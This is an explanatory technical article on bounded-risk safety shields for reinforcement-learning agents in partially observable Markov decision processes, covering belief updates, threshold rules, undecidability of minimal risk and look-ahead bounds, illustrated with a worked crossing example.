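# Bounded-risk shields over approximate belief spaces in POMDPs

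## What is a bounded-risk shield, and what must it compute?

A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking actions that are too dangerous according to a model of the agent's environment. The agent may be a robot, a planner or a policy that is still learning by trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning). The shield needs no information about how the agent chooses its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning, with safety requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

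A bounded-risk shield permits an action if the probability of a safety violation, now or at any later time, stays below a fixed threshold. This probability is hard to compute when the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. For example, an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the runway centreline may misjudge its position. The shield must then calculate risk from a probability distribution over the possible states, and the risk of an action depends partly on what the agent will learn afterwards.

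### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s' with probability T(s, a, s'), and the agent then receives observation o with probability Z(o | s'). If the agent could see the state, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The states the designer wants to rule out, such as collisions or falls, form a set called Bad. Reaching Bad is a violation, and Bad is absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of it.

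The crossing example is an invention for illustration, with numbers small enough to check by hand. An agent must cross a passage. A hazard lies on the left or on the right, with probability 0.5 each, and it stays where it is. The agent has three actions:

- Cross left or cross right. Crossing on the hazard's side is a violation. Crossing on the other side ends the task safely.
- Look. With probability 0.02 the look itself causes a violation (the agent leans out too far, say). Otherwise the agent gets a reading, "left" or "right", which names the hazard's true side with probability 0.8.

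A violation is visible at once and ends the run.

Since the state is hidden, the agent works with a belief b, the probability distribution over hidden states given all past actions and observations. Bayes' rule keeps it up to date. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write the update in two steps. For each possible new state s', compute the unnormalised weight

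u(s') = Z(o | s') · Σ_s T(s, a, s') · b(s),

and then divide every weight by their sum, so that the new belief adds up to one.

Suppose the agent starts with belief 0.5 in "hazard left", looks once, and reads "left". The weight of "hazard left" is 0.8 · 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.392, and the weight of "hazard right" is 0.2 · 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.098. Their sum is 0.49, so the belief in "hazard left" rises to 0.392 / 0.49 = 0.8. A second reading of "left" gives weights 0.6272 and 0.0392, which raises the belief to 0.941. A third raises it to 0.985.

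Each reading multiplies the odds of the side it indicates by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so two opposite readings cancel. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is the number of readings for one side minus the number for the other. At a lead of k, the more likely side has probability 4^k / (4^k + 1). For example, five "left" readings and four "right" readings produce the same belief as a single "left" reading.

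### Minimal risk and action risk

From belief 0.8, the weights in the update for another "left" reading add up to 0.6664, which is the probability of getting that reading. With probability 0.3136 the agent reads "right" and its belief returns to 0.5, and with probability 0.02 the look causes a violation. An action taken at one belief therefore leads to other beliefs with known probabilities. This defines another decision process, the belief MDP, whose states are the beliefs of the POMDP. It is fully observable, because the agent always knows its own belief, and it has infinitely many possible states.

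Two quantities on the belief MDP matter to a shield. The minimal risk R*(b) is the lowest probability of ever reaching Bad that any observation-based policy can achieve from belief b. The action risk R*(b, a) is the probability of ever reaching Bad if the agent takes action a at b and follows the safest policy from then on. Write P(o | b, a) for the probability of observation o, and b' for the belief that results from it. Then

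R*(b, a) = Σ_o P(o | b, a) · R*(b') and R*(b) = min_a R*(b, a),

with R* equal to one where a violation is certain and to zero where the task is safely over.

The "observation-based" restriction is important because an agent that could see the hazard in the crossing example would cross on the free side and run no risk. The minimal risk in that example comes entirely from the agent's inability to see the hazard.

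To find that price, start at the top of the ladder of leads. At a lead of three, crossing on the apparently free side fails with probability 1/65, or about 0.015. Any look costs at least 0.02. Crossing is therefore the safest choice there, and at every larger lead as well. Now suppose that the agent looks at all smaller leads, and let r0, r1 and r2 be its risk at leads of zero, one and two:

- r0 = 0.02 + 0.98 · r1
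- r1 = 0.02 + 0.6664 · r2 + 0.3136 · r0
- r2 = 0.02 + 0.7494 · (1/65) + 0.2306 · r1

The solution is r0 ≈ 0.106, r1 ≈ 0.088 and r2 ≈ 0.052. Crossing earlier would not lower the risk. At a lead of two, crossing fails with probability 1/17 ≈ 0.059, slightly more than r2, and the gap is much wider at smaller leads. These values are the minimal risks because no action improves on the assumed one at any belief, and a policy that looked forever would certainly end in a violation. The table lists them with the action risks.

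| Belief in the likelier side | Lead | R*(b, look) | R*(b, cross on the other side) | R*(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.500 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 0.088 |
| 0.941 | 2 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.052 |
| 0.985 | 3 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Crossing on the side where the hazard probably lies has an action risk equal to the belief itself, so it is never sensible.

The safest policy looks until one side has three more readings than the other, then crosses on the side with fewer. Its total risk is 0.106, of which about 0.092 comes from looking and 0.014 from crossing on the wrong side. Crossing at a lead of two readings would raise the total risk to 0.113, and crossing after a single reading would raise it to 0.216.

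The calculation is this short only because opposite readings cancel. If the sensor were right 80% of the time about a hazard on the left but 70% of the time about one on the right, a "left" reading would multiply the odds by 8/3 and a "right" reading would divide them by 7/2. No mixture of readings would then return the agent to an earlier belief, so the beliefs would no longer form a ladder.

### The threshold rule

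With these quantities in hand, the rule of a bounded-risk shield fits on one line. At belief b, permit action a if

R*(b, a) ≤ δ,

where δ is the threshold. In the crossing example with δ = 0.11, the shield permits only a look at the start and after one reading. At a lead of two it also permits crossing on the apparently free side. At a lead of three the same two actions remain open, and the choice between them is the agent's.

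The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a shield can enforce the rule. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action and the shield replaces it if necessary. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept the list as input. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, though it can interfere with learning unless the reward goes to the action the agent executed.

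The difference between pre-shields and post-shields matters little for risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert each kind into the other. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list of allowed choices for a pre-shield. Adding a fixed safe replacement for every choice outside a pre-shield's list turns it into a post-shield.

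After an action that this rule permits, some policy can still keep the probability of a violation, counted from the present belief, at or below δ. The agent need not follow that policy, and a series of permitted actions can add up to more risk than δ, as Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge. They accept this because a rule that also counted past risks would be hard to compute and would block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same choice for fully observed MDPs and give tractability as the reason.

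The threshold can also be too low for the shield to permit any action. In the crossing example with δ = 0.1, the shield permits no action at the start because even the safest one has a risk of 0.106. The smallest threshold that lets the agent begin is R*(b) at the initial belief.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, who introduced probabilistic shields for fully observed MDPs, avoid this problem with a relative threshold (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, 2018; conference version 2020, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*). Their shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor between zero and one, is no larger than the risk of the safest action. A larger factor makes the shield stricter, unlike a larger δ in the rule above. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck. They argue that in some states every action is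 dangerous, so it makes sense to compare the actions' risks.

Applied to beliefs with a factor of 0.5, the relative rule agrees with δ = 0.11 on the first three rows of the table. They differ at a lead of three, where only the relative rule blocks another look, because the look's risk of 0.034 is more than twice the 0.015 risk of crossing. The relative rule thus tolerates less risk when the agent is nearly safe than when it is in trouble. If some action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, for every positive factor.

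In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) compares absolute and relative thresholds on the probability of staying safe. If the best policy in a state stays safe with probability 0.75 and the threshold is 0.6, every action must meet 0.6 under the absolute rule, while the relative rule allows 0.45 (0.6 × 0.75). Cano Córdoba considers the absolute rule's strictness in critical states its advantage, and uses the safest action when the rule allows none. The absolute rule also helps anyone who has to justify a system, because δ is a probability of harm rather than a factor between two risks.

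R*(b) measures the minimal risk over an unlimited future. This works in the crossing example because every run ends. But a patrol robot with some small, unavoidable chance of an accident at each step will eventually have one, so its minimal risk is one at every belief, and a shield with any threshold below one would block every action. For this reason, Koenighofer and colleagues usually count only violations within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the battery life.

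The agent may also fail to notice a violation, as when a robot contaminates a sample and carries on. The belief then assigns Bad the probability that a violation has already happened. R*(b) is at least this probability, since nothing undoes a violation. Suppose the agent did not notice accidents caused by looking, and the readings went on as before. After six looks, the belief would give Bad a probability of 1 − 0.98^6, about 0.114, and a shield with δ = 0.11 would block every action from then on, whatever the readings. A designer who wants to judge only future risk can remove the probability on Bad and rescale the rest before applying the rule. The threshold then limits the risk of a violation given that none has happened yet, which is a weaker requirement.

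### Why not insist on zero risk?

Most shields for POMDPs do without a threshold and demand certainty. The main reference is Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their shield keeps track of the support of the belief, that is, the set of states with positive probability, and ignores the probabilities themselves. A support is winning if some observation-based policy avoids Bad with probability one, knowing only that the state lies in that set. The shield permits an action only if every support that can result from it is winning. (Carr and colleagues also require that a goal remain reachable, because a shield for avoidance alone can end up blocking every action.)

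This design reduces the infinite belief space to a finite collection of sets, because if one belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support. The collection is still large, because n states have 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes the resulting model as finite but exponential. Whether a winning policy exists is nevertheless decidable, and Carr and colleagues rely on practical solvers for it. The shield also requires no probabilities, which is a strong argument for it when nobody trusts the estimated ones. It requires the list of possible transitions, and for pure avoidance the list can also include transitions that cannot occur.

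The weakness is that the shield treats a one-in-a-billion chance the same as a one-in-two chance. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, give the example of a robot on a slippery grid, where each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot is in the second or third cell of a row, and the fifth cell holds an obstacle. Their shield forbids a move east because the robot might slide into the obstacle from the third cell. The immediate risk of that move is 0.2 times the probability that the robot is in the third cell. If the robot were 99.9% sure it was in the second cell, the risk would be only 0.0002, but the shield would still forbid the move.

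In the crossing example, a support-based shield permits no actions. Readings are never fully reliable, so both sides always remain possible and crossing can always go wrong. Looking can go wrong too. If looking were harmless, the shield would let the agent look any number of times but still never let it cross, even after fifty readings in a row for the same side.

The example above is invented, but Scarbro and Mangal reach a similar conclusion about control problems such as aircraft taxiing, where they describe the support-based shield as sound but possibly too conservative to be usable. Neural network perception is hard for this shield to handle because a network may occasionally confuse almost any two states, so the set of possible states hardly ever shrinks. Koenighofer and colleagues make the general point about faulty sensors that leaving failures out of the model is too optimistic,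 while assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Assigning probabilities to failures is a compromise between these two assumptions.

The threshold rule for beliefs joins these two lines of work by applying the absolute threshold from observed MDPs to the belief MDP. Very little has been published on this combination, although both lines are well studied. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) noted that existing shields for POMDPs dealt only with almost-sure safety, which requires that violations have probability zero.

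One reason is computational. The support-based shield needs a finite table of sets, whereas the threshold rule needs the number R*(b, a), which no algorithm can compute for every POMDP. A practical shield therefore has to compare an estimate with δ. The direction of the estimate's error matters as much as its size. In the crossing example, if δ = 0.1 and the shield uses a lower bound of 0.09 on the risk of the initial look, it permits the look even though the true risk of 0.106 exceeds δ. If δ = 0.11 and it uses an upper bound of 0.12, it blocks the look, which is the only action it should have permitted. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend upper bounds when exact values can't be computed. This prevents the shield from permitting actions whose risk exceeds δ, but it may also block some whose risk does not.

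## Why can the minimal risk not be computed exactly in general?

A bounded-risk shield has to decide whether R*(b, a) ≤ δ. In the crossing example, solving three linear equations was enough. For POMDPs in general, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model, however long it runs.

The best-known result of this kind, proved by Madani, Hanks and Condon in 2003, is that no algorithm can compute the maximal probability of reaching a set of target states in a POMDP, or even approximate it up to a non-trivial constant, as summarised in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). A shield needs the minimal probability of reaching Bad, which is one minus the maximal probability of avoiding Bad forever. Avoiding a set forever is a different task from reaching a set eventually, so the theorem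 does not automatically apply. For safety, there is a counterpart to the result on exact computation but not to the one on approximation.

Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, also study the probability of reaching Bad, but they ask whether every policy keeps it below a threshold. That is the right question if an intruder chooses the policy. For a shield, the question is whether at least one policy keeps the probability below the threshold.

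### The threshold problem for safety

The result that applies to shields comes from work on monitors, which are programs that watch a stream of events and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2009) studies monitors that make random choices. Such a monitor has finitely many states, and each event moves it between states with fixed probabilities. Once it enters its reject state, it never leaves.

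If we treat the monitor's events as actions and its reject state as Bad, the monitor becomes a POMDP whose agent receives no observations. A policy for this agent is an infinite sequence of actions. Choosing the sequence at random doesn't help, because the resulting risk is an average of the risks of the sequences. Chadha and colleagues prove that, for thresholds strictly between zero and one, no algorithm can decide whether some sequence has a rejection probability at or below the threshold. An algorithm that decided R*(b) ≤ δ for all POMDPs would decide this too, so none exists. This still holds if the agent notices a violation at once, because its later actions cannot change the risk.

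The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple kind of program that can compute anything a computer can. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a machine ever halts. The monitor reads a sequence that is supposed to record the machine's run and checks it for mistakes. Checking that the counters have the right values from one step to the next is difficult with finitely many states, so the monitor tosses coins as it reads. In this construction, a rejection probability of 1/2 or less is possible exactly when the machine runs forever.

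*The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, 2011) gives a second proof, based on the Post correspondence problem. In this problem, each letter of an alphabet has two strings of digits, and the question is whether there is a word for which joining the letters' first strings gives the same result as joining their second strings. No algorithm can decide this for all alphabets. The proof uses a model in which the agent spells out a word and then stops. Its probability of staying safe is 1/8, minus a penalty if the two joined strings differ, plus a tiny bonus that shrinks so quickly with the word's length that it never outweighs a penalty. The minimal risk is therefore exactly 7/8 if the problem has no solution, and slightly less if it has one.

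This holds even for models in which every action has some chance of ending the run. In the crossing example, a look ends the run with probability 0.02 and a crossing always ends it. The probability that the run is still going after h steps is therefore at most 0.98^h, and later steps can change the risk by no more than that. In such models a program can approximate the minimal risk as closely as desired, but it can't always determine whether the risk is exactly 7/8 or slightly less.

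### Infinitely many beliefs and unlimited memory

In general, we cannot find R*(b) by building the belief MDP and solving it, because the agent may never stop reaching new beliefs. Bork and colleagues point out that each action leads from a belief to only finitely many others, but that the chain of successors can go on forever. This already happens in the crossing example with unequal sensor errors.

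The minimal risk can sometimes be computed exactly even when there are infinitely many cases. The original crossing example has infinitely many leads, but those above three do not affect the calculation. A general algorithm would have to find such a cut-off in every model, which the theorem shows is impossible.

The agent's memory also helps explain the difficulty. The safest policy in the crossing example only needs to remember the current lead, which takes a handful of memory states. The risk of any such finite-memory policy is easy to compute, because the memory states and hidden states together form a finite Markov chain (a random process without choices), and linear equations give its probability of reaching Bad.

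In some POMDPs, no finite-memory policy achieves the minimal risk. If one always did, a program could list the finite-memory policies and would eventually find one with risk at most δ whenever R*(b) ≤ δ. As the next argument shows, this would make the problem decidable. The two-counter machine suggests why finite memory can be insufficient, since a policy that has to spell out a run with ever-growing counters can't do it with a fixed amount of memory.

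### Danger can always be confirmed

The minimal h-step risk R_h(b) is the lowest probability of reaching Bad within h steps. It cannot fall as h grows, because a violation within h steps is also a violation within h + 1 steps. It also never exceeds R*(b), so it converges to some limit r ≤ R*(b).

The value r cannot be smaller than R*(b). It would be smaller if the agent could put off the danger for any number of steps chosen in advance but not forever, which is impossible because the agent has only finitely many ways to act for h steps.

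An h-step policy is a tree with a first action, a branch for each observation that may follow, a next action on each branch, and so on. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many trees of each height. We call a tree good if its risk within its h steps is at most r. There are good trees of every height, since R_h(b) ≤ r for every h. Cutting the last step off a good tree leaves a good tree, since removing a step cannot increase the risk.

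So every good tree extends a shorter good tree, and each has finitely many one-step extensions. By König's lemma, such a structure, if infinite, contains an endless chain in which each tree extends the one before. The chain defines a single policy for the whole future. The policy's risk within h steps is at most r for every h, so its total risk is also at most r. Hence R*(b) = r, and some policy attains the minimum. Chadha and colleagues give this compactness argument for sequences of actions. Replacing sequences with trees extends it to agents that receive observations.

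The argument yields a search procedure that computes R_1(b), R_2(b) and so on until a value exceeds δ. If R*(b) > δ, the search stops after finitely many steps, which proves that no policy meets the threshold. At the start of the crossing example, the minimal risk is 0.020 within one step, 0.084 within five and 0.101 within nine, so nine steps are enough to show that no policy meets a threshold of 0.1. With δ = 0.11, the values never exceed the threshold, so the search never ends.

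No comparable search can confirm R*(b) ≤ δ for every POMDP in which it is true. If one existed, a program could run both searches side by side. One of them would always stop, so the program would decide a question that Chadha and colleagues proved undecidable.

### Permission needs a policy

A shield can justify permitting an action by using a concrete policy that takes over after the action and has a proved risk of at most δ. In the crossing example, the safest policy has a risk of 0.106, which proves that the shield may permit the first look when δ = 0.11. Finding no danger during look-ahead could not have proved this, however far ahead the search went.

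The search for such a policy succeeds whenever the minimal risk R*(b) is strictly below the threshold. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that in every POMDP, finite-memory policies can come arbitrarily close to the best possible long-run average reward. Safety is the special case in which each step outside Bad earns a reward of one and each step in Bad earns zero. A run then averages one if it avoids Bad forever and zero if it enters Bad, because it can never leave. The best possible average is therefore 1 − R*(b), so for every ε > 0 some finite-memory policy has a risk of at most R*(b) + ε.

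A program that lists finite-memory policies and computes their risks will therefore find one with risk below δ whenever R*(b) < δ. For agents without observations, Chadha and colleagues had already shown that it is enough to search action sequences that eventually repeat the same block forever. The only case that neither search settles is when R*(b) = δ and no finite-memory policy attains the minimum.

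Together, the two searches also approximate the minimal risk to any precision. Look-ahead gives lower bounds that rise to R*(b), and finite-memory policies give upper bounds that fall to it. This is an inference from the two theorems, and it explains why the inapproximability result of Madani, Hanks and Condon does not carry over to shields. When the aim is to reach a goal, a concrete policy and a search that stops after h steps both give lower bounds on the highest probability of success. Neither rules out a better policy, because the agent might reach the goal later.

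A shield that accepts a small margin ε can therefore always reach a decision eventually. It permits an action once it finds a policy that keeps the risk at or below δ, and blocks the action once the look-ahead risk exceeds δ − ε. It never permits an action whose risk exceeds δ, and it may wrongly block only actions whose risk lies between δ − ε and δ.

In practice the larger obstacle is time. These arguments don't guarantee that a short look-ahead or a small policy is enough, and a shield has to answer before the agent's next move. Even an approximate answer over a limited number of steps can take a long time to compute. *Multiple-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) considers the problem of distinguishing POMDPs in which some policy earns an expected payoff of at least zero from POMDPs in which every policy falls short of zero by a given amount. This problem is PSPACE-hard,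 meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time in the worst case. The amount used in the proof is exponentially small, so the result doesn't rule out fast methods for coarse estimates.

### Decidable cases

The undecidability results cover thresholds strictly between zero and one. Whether zero risk is achievable remains decidable, and support-based shields rely on this. Deciding it takes exponential time in the worst case, and Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) use this known hardness in their own hardness proof in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) describes models in which every finite-memory policy with zero risk needs exponentially many memory states. Algorithms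 can also decide whether R*(b) is exactly one.

If policies can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, then some policy has a risk of exactly zero. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol show this for agents without observations, and the compactness argument gives the same conclusion for all POMDPs. When the agent must instead reach a goal, policies may bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to one without any policy attaining it, and whether they can come that close is undecidable.

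For thresholds in between, a fixed limit on the number of steps, such as the one Koenighofer and colleagues use, makes the problem decidable because there are only finitely many policies to compare. Listing them all is still impractical. The crossing example, with three actions and two readings, already has about 229 million five-step policies.

The problem is also decidable if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, since the belief MDP is then an ordinary finite MDP, which can be solved in time polynomial in its size. Acyclic models, in which no state can recur before the run ends, always have this property, but Bork and colleagues note that their belief MDPs may be exponentially large. There is probably no efficient way to avoid this in general. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) considers agents that see the state but don't know which of two MDPs they are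 in. Even in this setting, and without cycles, deciding whether a single policy can meet given safety probabilities is NP-hard.

Many planners use discounting instead, which gives an event less weight the later it occurs. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, name discounting and fixed horizons as the usual ways to make POMDPs tractable. But a discounted risk is only a lower bound on the true risk, so it can make a policy look safer than it is. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation after 100 steps counts as only 0.37 of a violation.

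Recent work has looked for classes of POMDPs in which the agent cannot stay uncertain forever. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) calls a POMDP weakly revealing if the agent, whatever it does, learns the exact state infinitely often with probability one. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The paper gives exact algorithms for many long-run specifications in these classes, but only for satisfying them with probability one. These results add little for shields, because whether zero risk is achievable is already decidable in every POMDP.

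Later results do cover numerical probabilities. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) gives an exponential-time method for belief-reachability, in which the target is a set of beliefs. Its proof limits the number of steps that matter and rounds the beliefs, keeping the total error below a chosen ε. Asadi and colleagues show that the long-run average reward can be approximated in exponential time if, at every step, the agent has some chance of observing the state. With the rewards used above, where each step outside Bad earns one, their algorithm also approximates the minimal risk.

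The crossing example is not revealing, because no reading ever shows with certainty which side the hazard is on. If the latest reading counts as part of the visible state, the example is a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the class that Fijalkow and colleagues study. This class includes models in which the agent starts with a probability for each of several environments and sees everything except which one it is in. For every POMDP in the class, an algorithm can approximate the maximal probability of reaching a goal, so even the problem of Madani, Hanks and Condon becomes approximable.

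A designer can make a model revealing by adding an occasional perfect reading of the state, but this changes the problem. Belly and colleagues do this to the tiger problem, a textbook POMDP in which an agent listens at two doors before opening one, and note that it makes the task easier. They call the general version of this change an optimistic semantics. An agent can always ignore the extra information, so if no policy satisfies a specification with probability one in the changed model, none does in the original. For the same reason, the minimal risk in the changed model is a lower bound on the true minimal risk. A shield can use this bound to rule out actions that are too dangerous, but not to justify permitting an action.

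## What does looking a fixed number of steps ahead establish?

A shield can estimate an action's risk by considering everything that could happen in the next h steps. Some runs may still be unfinished at that point. Counting them as safe gives a lower bound on the true risk, while counting them as failures gives an upper bound.

### Building the tree

The shield starts from the current belief b. For each action and each observation that can follow it, the shield computes the probability of the observation and the updated belief. It repeats this from every new belief until it has built a tree h actions deep. The beliefs at the ends of the branches are the frontier beliefs.

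The shield then works back from the frontier to the root, using the recursion for R* with a count t of the steps left:

R_0(b) = b(Bad),

R_t(b, a) = Σ_o P(o | b, a) · R_{t−1}(b') and R_t(b) = min_a R_t(b, a).

In the first line, a run at the frontier counts as a violation only if it has already reached Bad. At every earlier belief, the shield averages over the observations and takes the minimum over the actions, because the agent controls only the actions.

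In the crossing example with h = 2, the root belief is 0.5, so crossing either way has a risk of 0.5. Looking causes a violation with probability 0.02, and otherwise leads to a belief of 0.8 in one side or the other, with probability 0.49 each. One step remains at those beliefs, and the safest action is to look again, with a risk of 0.02, since even the better crossing has a risk of 0.2. The estimated risk of the first look is therefore 0.02 + 2 · 0.49 · 0.02 = 0.0396.

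The estimated risk is 0.02 with one step of look-ahead and 0.0588 with three, while the true risk is 0.106. A shield with δ = 0.05 and h = 2 permits the first look, although the look's true risk is more than twice the threshold. With h = 3, the shield would block it. The estimates are low because the safest plans of up to three steps consist only of looks, so the estimates leave out the risk of the eventual crossing.

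The gap can be much larger than this. A drone might fly too far to get home on its remaining battery, so that it will crash 30 steps later whatever it does. With h = 10, the estimated risk of every action stays at zero for the next 20 steps and then jumps to one, by which time the shield can no longer prevent the crash.

### The size of the tree

With |A| actions and |O| observations, each level can have |A| · |O| times as many beliefs as the one before, so the frontier can hold (|A||O|)^h beliefs after h steps. With ten actions and two observations, that is 3.2 million beliefs at five steps and about ten trillion at ten.

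Merging equal beliefs on the same level can greatly reduce this number. Twenty looks in the crossing example can produce 2^20 sequences of readings, or about a million, but only 21 different beliefs, because only the number of "left" readings matters. This remains true if the sensor errs more often on one side, but it depends on the hazard staying where it is. If the hazard could change sides between looks, recent readings would be more informative than old ones, so most orders of the same readings would lead to different beliefs and merging would reduce the number only slightly.

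The recursion can also run for all beliefs at once instead of from one root. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, consider exact methods of this kind suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states. A shield only needs the tree below the agent's current belief, so computing just that tree is usually the better choice.

### When the horizon is real

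The value R_h is exact if the task ends after h steps, which is how Lauri and colleagues define a finite-horizon POMDP. In such a problem, the best action depends on both the belief and the number of decisions left, so the shield has to reduce its horizon by one after each action. On a three-step mission in the crossing example, it compares δ with three-step risks at the start, two-step risks after the first action and one-step risks before the last action. With δ = 0.05, it correctly blocks the first look, because every policy has a three-step risk of at least 0.0588.

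The designer of such a shield should check that running out of time is acceptable, because the safest three-step policy looks three times and never crosses. If failing to cross is harmful, the designer should model it as a violation.

Shields for observed MDPs often look h steps ahead at every decision, however long the task lasts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines one such shield. It permits an action if some policy can then keep the h-step risk at or below a threshold θ. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the best available. Like the plain threshold rule, it does not account for risk taken at earlier steps.

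Applying this rule to beliefs makes a short horizon hard to notice. In the crossing example with θ = 0.05, the shield permits the first look at both h = 2 and h = 3, so the agent behaves the same way. At h = 2, the shield permits the look because its calculated risk is within the threshold, but this calculation wrongly implies that the threshold can be met. At h = 3, it permits the look because no safer action exists.

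There are still good reasons to use a moving horizon. Some tasks, such as the patrol robot's, never end, and Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that model errors can add up over time. Their shield computes exactly how safely the agent can get through the next h steps, but this result does not bound the risk of the whole mission.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes between two limits that "always" could refer to: a limit on the probability of any violation during a mission, and a limit that applies separately at each moment. A robot with an independent 1% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of 100 steps meets a 1% limit at every step but has a 63% chance of at least one violation. If Bad is absorbing, the two limits are equivalent, because the probability of being in Bad at the end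 includes every earlier violation.

### Values at the frontier

A shield can bound risk more tightly with the same tree by using tighter bounds at the frontier. Because averages and minima preserve inequalities, if every frontier value is a lower bound on the minimal risk there, the root value is a lower bound on the minimal risk at the root. The same holds for upper bounds.

Zero is the simplest lower bound. A better one is the risk under full observability. Let m(s) be the minimal risk from state s for an agent that sees the state. Then

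L(b) = Σ_s b(s) · m(s)

never exceeds R*(b), because seeing the state cannot make the agent less safe. Bork and colleagues use the same idea where an adversary tries to reach Bad, and there it gives an upper bound on the maximal probability.

With this bound, one step of look-ahead is enough to detect the danger to a drone that cannot return, because m(s) = 1 in every state the drone might be in. The bound adds nothing in the crossing example, because an agent that could see the hazard would run no risk. In general, the bound helps less when the agent would be safer with perfect sight.

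*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) describes two refinements. It states them for rewards, so lower and upper bounds swap when they are applied to risk. The first, QMDP, assumes that the agent sees the state only after its next action. For risk, it takes the minimum over a of Σ_s b(s) Σ_s' T(s, a, s') · m(s'). One more level of look-ahead with L at the new frontier gives the same value, because averaging L over the observations gives the same number as ignoring them. A two-step tree with QMDP values therefore gives 0.0588 for the first look, and a shield with δ = 0.05 correctly blocks that look. The second refinement, the fast informed bound, partly accounts for uncertainty about the next state. It is never worse than QMDP, but it is no better in the crossing example, because the hazard never moves.

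At a frontier belief, 1 is always a valid upper bound on the risk. We can lower it by choosing a fallback policy and computing its risk ρ(s) from each hidden state s. The policy's risk at the frontier belief b is then Σ_s b(s) · ρ(s), which takes almost no time to compute during a run. The simplest fallback policies repeat one action forever. Ross and colleagues call these blind policies and warn that their bounds are quick to compute but usually loose.

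The table shows how these choices affect the estimated minimal risk at belief 0.5, where the true value is 0.106. The last two columns use fallback policies. One crosses immediately on the side more likely to be free, and the other keeps looking until one side leads by at least two readings, then crosses.

| Steps h | Frontier value zero | Frontier value one | Cross at once | Cross at a lead of two |
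|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.216 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.216 | 0.144 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.106 |

With δ = 0.11, the shield must search nine steps ahead to justify the first look if its fallback is to cross at once, but only three steps ahead with the better fallback. Developing a good fallback before deployment can therefore greatly reduce the search needed during the run.

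Each upper bound comes with a policy that follows the tree's safest actions and then switches to the fallback. The shield needs such a policy to justify permitting an action. If δ lies between an action's lower and upper bounds, the shield can extend the tree, and point-based methods offer good ways to choose where.

Linking each repeated belief back to its first appearance improves the shield further. The tree becomes a finite graph, which the shield can solve as an ordinary MDP without a step limit. Bork and colleagues cut off exploration in this way and send the cut branches to Bad. Suppose the shield explores the beliefs at leads of zero, one and two and places the frontier at a lead of three. A frontier value of zero then gives 0.092 at the start, and a value of one gives 0.113. If the shield also explores a lead of three, both values give the exact answer, 0.106, because crossing there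 is safer than looking, whichever frontier value is used.

Few models are this convenient. Bork and colleagues warn that exploration can get stuck in regions far from the goal, and that beliefs may converge slowly without the cut-off method detecting it.

### A bound from winning supports

A frontier value of one counts every unfinished run as lost, which is a problem in tasks that never end. If a robot patrols a safe corridor forever, its run is unfinished at every horizon, so the upper bound stays at one however far ahead the shield looks.

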